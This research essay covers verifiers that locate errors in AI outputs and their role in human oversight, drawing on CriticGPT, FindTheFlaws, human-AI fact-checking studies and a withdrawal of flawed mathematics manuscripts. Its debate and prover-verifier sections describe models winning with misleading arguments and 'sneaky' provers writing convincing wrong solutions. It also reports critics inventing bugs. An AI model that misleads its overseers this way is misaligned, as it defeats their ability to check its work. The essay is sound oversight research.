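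A decisive test would apply one verifier, without further training, to perhaps five generators from different developers, none of which had produced the verifier's training data. The generators would include weak and strong ones, and ideally some of similar strength that make different kinds of mistakes. People would mark the errors in a sample of each generator's outputs, so that the verifier's accuracy at locating errors could be compared with how much it improved the outputs.

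The verifier would examine each image once, and its verdict, instruction and box would be saved. One editor would then receive the same rejected images in four versions:

1. the verdict and an instruction with no location in it, such as "there should be two cats, not three";
2. the same, plus the verifier's box;
3. the same, plus a box of equal size in a random place;
4. the same, plus a box drawn by a person.

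Versions 1 and 2 differ only in the verifier's location, so the difference between their results measures how much that location helps. The instruction must not reveal the location, or it would supply some of the same information as the box. The random box tests whether a box helps wherever it is placed, perhaps by limiting how much the editor changes. If even the human box brings no improvement, the editor probably doesn't use boxes or can't make the repair. The rejected images should include the verifier's false alarms, since a real repair system would edit those too.

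People would judge the results without knowing which version they were looking at, counting both repairs and new damage. In a study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, annotators compared repairs made with two kinds of feedback and saw a difference in about 15% of cases. If the same held here and the box produced the better image in 65% of those cases, about 570 rejected images per generator would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

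For training, the test on each generator would compare penalties inside the verifier's boxes with the same total penalty spread evenly over the image. The BoxFlow-GRPO results don't include this comparison.

Xu and colleagues' translation experiment was already a small version of the repair test. For images, *LEDGE* would be a good starting point. GenEval's detector already outlines the objects it finds, so it could supply reference boxes for extra or wrongly coloured objects. A person would still need to decide where missing objects should go.

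## What located errors add to human oversight

A verifier's output can also go to a person instead of an image editor or a training program. People have to judge what general-purpose models produce, but many outputs are too long or too specialised for them to check in full. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed short programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than a language model did.

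Medical experts have similar trouble. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians assessed each of GPT-4's answers to 319 difficult exam questions, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. In 97 cases, neither clinician chose the answer in the official key, although the key may sometimes have been wrong. Researchers call methods for helping people make such judgements *scalable oversight* or *amplified oversight*.

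### From "is this right?" to "is this step wrong?"

A person has to check every step of a solution to confirm that the answer follows from it, but only has to work out 80 − 12 to confirm that step 3 of the jar problem is wrong. One real error is often enough to send an output back, and if the verifier has located it, the person can confirm it quickly even in a very long output.

Marking the location of errors saves work only if most alarms are real, and it is safe only if an output with no marked errors is probably sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain an error. A verifier marks the error in 40 of those 50 and raises a false alarm on 95 of the 950 sound outputs. A person then has 135 marked places to check instead of 1,000 whole outputs, and about 30% of the alarms are real. Of the 865 unmarked outputs, 10 are faulty, so the chance of an error is 1.2% in an unmarked output, compared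 with 5% across all outputs.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, one verifier rejected only 17% of a strong generator's wrong mathematics answers. If the verifier here catches the same share of faulty outputs, and its false-alarm rate is unchanged, 4.6% of the outputs with a clean report are faulty. A clean report then gives the person almost no information, even if every error the verifier does mark is real.

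False alarms can also take longer to check than real errors. A person can confirm a bad subtraction at a glance, but may have to read the first 39 steps of a proof to dismiss a false complaint that step 40 is unjustified.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of this idea with CriticGPT, which they built from a GPT-4 model. It quotes suspicious parts of a program and comments on each. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded each one, then rated critiques of the altered programs. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that was merely persuasive.

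CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did. On programs with natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did.

More comments meant more real bugs and more invented ones. The system wrote 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

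reward score + c × number of quoted passages

Here the reward score is a model's estimate of how highly people would rate the critique, and c is a constant. Raising c favours longer critiques, which miss fewer errors but contain more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required a separate set of human ratings.

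Contractors also received CriticGPT's comments as a draft they could edit. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. These teams found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did, but more than people working without help. The contractors improved the result mainly by removing false alarms, which is the division of labour the argument for located errors predicts.

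CriticGPT also found errors in answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison combines the benefit of choosing which answers to recheck with that of showing people what to look for. Some reviewers may also have accepted a weak criticism because it was in front of them.

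Critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct program from a pair when the problems were hard competition problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose, without running either program. McAleese and colleagues had sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to these problems, and a single critique from an early version of the critic usually couldn't find the bug in the faulty program.

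### When people defer to the verifier

A person who accepts whatever the verifier reports adds no check of their own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it.

How much people defer to an AI fact-checker depends on what they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

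Jain and colleagues then tried ten forms of assistance on the sentences left to people. People relied too much on the fact-checker when they saw its reasoning, verdict and confidence. Showing them only its search results and selected quotations helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading forms of assistance made them less accurate.

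An error location can also steer a person's judgement. "Step 3 is wrong" gives a verdict, while "compare step 3 with this passage" only directs attention and might leave more of the judgement to the person. However, the result from Jain and colleagues may not carry over to error locations, because they used single sentences, which leave little to locate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found smaller benefits on a wider range of questions. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases, so there was little room for people to improve on it. On the questions where the model was least confident, it scored 37.7% alone. People scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations. They improved mostly by adopting good suggestions rather than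 by catching more bad ones. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong.

The latest evidence on critiques is very thin and covers only one research paper. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of that paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four readers' judgement, but people who share the same information would tend to agree more anyway.

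### How experts and models compare

To test whether an overseer has found the real error, researchers need to know what it is. FindTheFlaws provides five datasets for this purpose:

- **Adversarial MedQA** has the medical questions described above, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly.
- **GPQA Diamond Plus** has science questions with deceptive solutions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, checked or rewrote each one so that it would fool a non-expert with internet access.
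- **Modified TheoremQA** has 95 mathematics and science solutions, each in a correct version and one with an inserted error.
- **Python650** has 648 programming problems, each with a correct or faulty program and written arguments for and against it.
- **CELS** has 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. At least two experts checked every sentence.

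In the AAAI conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025 on these datasets. The verdict columns show F1 scores for recognising correct work. The error columns show the share of faulty items for which a Claude model judged that the model or expert had named the same error as the reference.

| Dataset | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Error, best model | Error, experts |
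|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.344 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | – | 0.691 | – |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | – | 0.874 | – |
| Python650, programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Python650, arguments | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.596 |
| CELS, law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.587 |
| CELS, Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
| CELS, surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.846 |

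Experts were ahead in six cases, but by at most 0.027, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all six. The clearest human lead was on Lojban, where the expert did significantly better than every model except OpenAI's o3. The best model was far ahead on medicine, although the only expert was one clinician, and a panel might have done better. All of these models now have successors, so any remaining human lead has probably shrunk.

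The experts' marks are also an inexact standard. In the surgery arguments, both reviewers objected to 598 sentences, but only one objected to another 479.

### Rejecting a wrong answer for the wrong reason

Most tests of oversight methods measure only whether a judge (a person or a trusted model) reaches the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. A judge might reject a faulty proof because it is vaguely worded, without noticing the false step. That habit works only as long as vague wording and false steps occur together, so it fails when a stronger generator writes false proofs in clear, confident prose. This failure can't be predicted from the judge's record of right verdicts.

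Correct verdicts often rest on bad reasoning. Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 Python650 arguments that had reached the right conclusion about a program. These problems are also hard to identify. When asked to explain what was wrong with such an argument, the best model matched the experts' explanation only 40.1% of the time, and other experts matched it only 26.4% of the time. The low human figure suggests that some of the reference explanations were debatable. Meta-verification is meant to catch bad reasoning during training, but human overseers also need protection against it.

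Known error locations would make tests of three oversight methods more informative. In *critique*, a model points out flaws to a judge. Researchers could check directly whether those flaws match the ones experts found.

In *debate*, two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. If the judge's accuracy falls on harder questions, the questions may be harder to judge, or the debaters may be winning with misleading arguments because the truth no longer gives them an advantage. The second possibility is worse because training would then reward dishonesty. The judge's verdicts alone can't show which explanation is right, but comparing the debaters' objections with the known errors could.

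Debate also has a problem known as *obfuscated arguments*. A debater can present a long argument that must be wrong somewhere, but neither side can find the faulty step, so the judge has no single step to check.

In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model has to convince a weaker one that its solution is right. If people struggle more to check the solutions as the problems get harder, marked errors would help show whether the strong model is resorting to misleading arguments. They would also show which subjects a given verifier can handle.

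### One wrong sign in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model that reported progress on 372 problems. Few people could check even one manuscript in full. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

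A sign error is a single character, so once someone has pointed it out, a specialist can check it without reviewing the rest of the paper. In this case, the error also invalidated two other manuscripts that relied on the same construction. A verifier that read either manuscript by itself might have found no faulty step, because the reasoning could be sound if the construction were correct. To locate such an error, a verifier has to trace a result back to the work it relies on.

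That doesn't mean the other 719 manuscripts are free of errors. OpenAI said the collection was at different stages of verification, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes its warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Unformalised results are those without a version that the proof checker Lean can read. For the formalised ones, Lean's acceptance is strong evidence that the proof is valid, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

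### Failures without a single place

Some failures have no sign or step to point to. A summary of a drug trial might leave out a serious side effect, or mention it only in the last line after a page about the benefits. Every sentence would be true, so a verifier that checks sentences one by one would report no errors.

Omissions are the easiest of these failures to handle, because a verifier can compare the output with a list of what it should contain and name the missing item, provided someone thought to list it. Misleading emphasis is harder, because it may come from the order or proportions of the whole text. The CELS reviewers could mark a sentence as true but misleading, but this works only when a single sentence creates the false impression.

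A bad overall plan can also produce steps that are each sensible. If a program stores its data in an unsuitable way, every function may work as described while the program as a whole is too slow to use. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that complex bugs may be spread over many lines and hard to locate, and that they did not study such cases.

Deception may be another example. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini divide questions into smaller parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised human accuracy by 25 points for reading comprehension and 10 for fact-finding. It did not improve accuracy on any of the three deception-detection tests. They suggest that the model broke down the topic of the conversation instead of asking whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. The samples were small, but the explanation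 is plausible, since a deceptive pattern may appear only when someone compares several statements that each look innocent.

For such failures, a verifier could describe the problem with the whole output and list the passages that support the description. A person would then compare those passages and judge whether the description is right. This is slower than checking one subtraction but faster than reviewing the output without help. When a verifier can flag only single locations, its clean reports should at least list the kinds of failure they don't cover.

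### What a weaker verifier can still find

Oversight is most needed when the generator is more capable than anyone or anything checking it. Stronger generators tend to make subtler errors, so a weaker verifier will miss more of them. But a verifier can still find some of the faults in an output it couldn't have produced, by redoing a calculation, comparing a quotation with its source, running a test or noticing that page 3 contradicts page 30.

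Verifiers can misplace errors that require understanding the whole problem. On GPQA Diamond Plus, the best model identified the first error in 69.1% of the deceptive solutions. When o3 was also given the correct solution, it agreed with the experts about the first error 78.5% of the time. A weaker verifier doesn't normally have the correct solution, and would still misplace some errors if it did.

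An AI assistant can help people even when it is less accurate than they are. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI fact-checker was less accurate than people on the sentences left to them, but the evidence it had collected still improved their judgements because they could check it for themselves.

Another approach is to make the generator's work easier to check. Recchia and colleagues describe an experiment with a prover-verifier game in which one prover learned to write correct solutions, a "sneaky" one learned to write convincing wrong ones, and a smaller verifier learned to tell them apart. On grade-school mathematics, this produced solutions that were easier to check but modestly less accurate than those from training for correct answers alone. It is much harder to say whether this would also work on problems that people can't solve themselves, because someone still has to know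 which training solutions are wrong.
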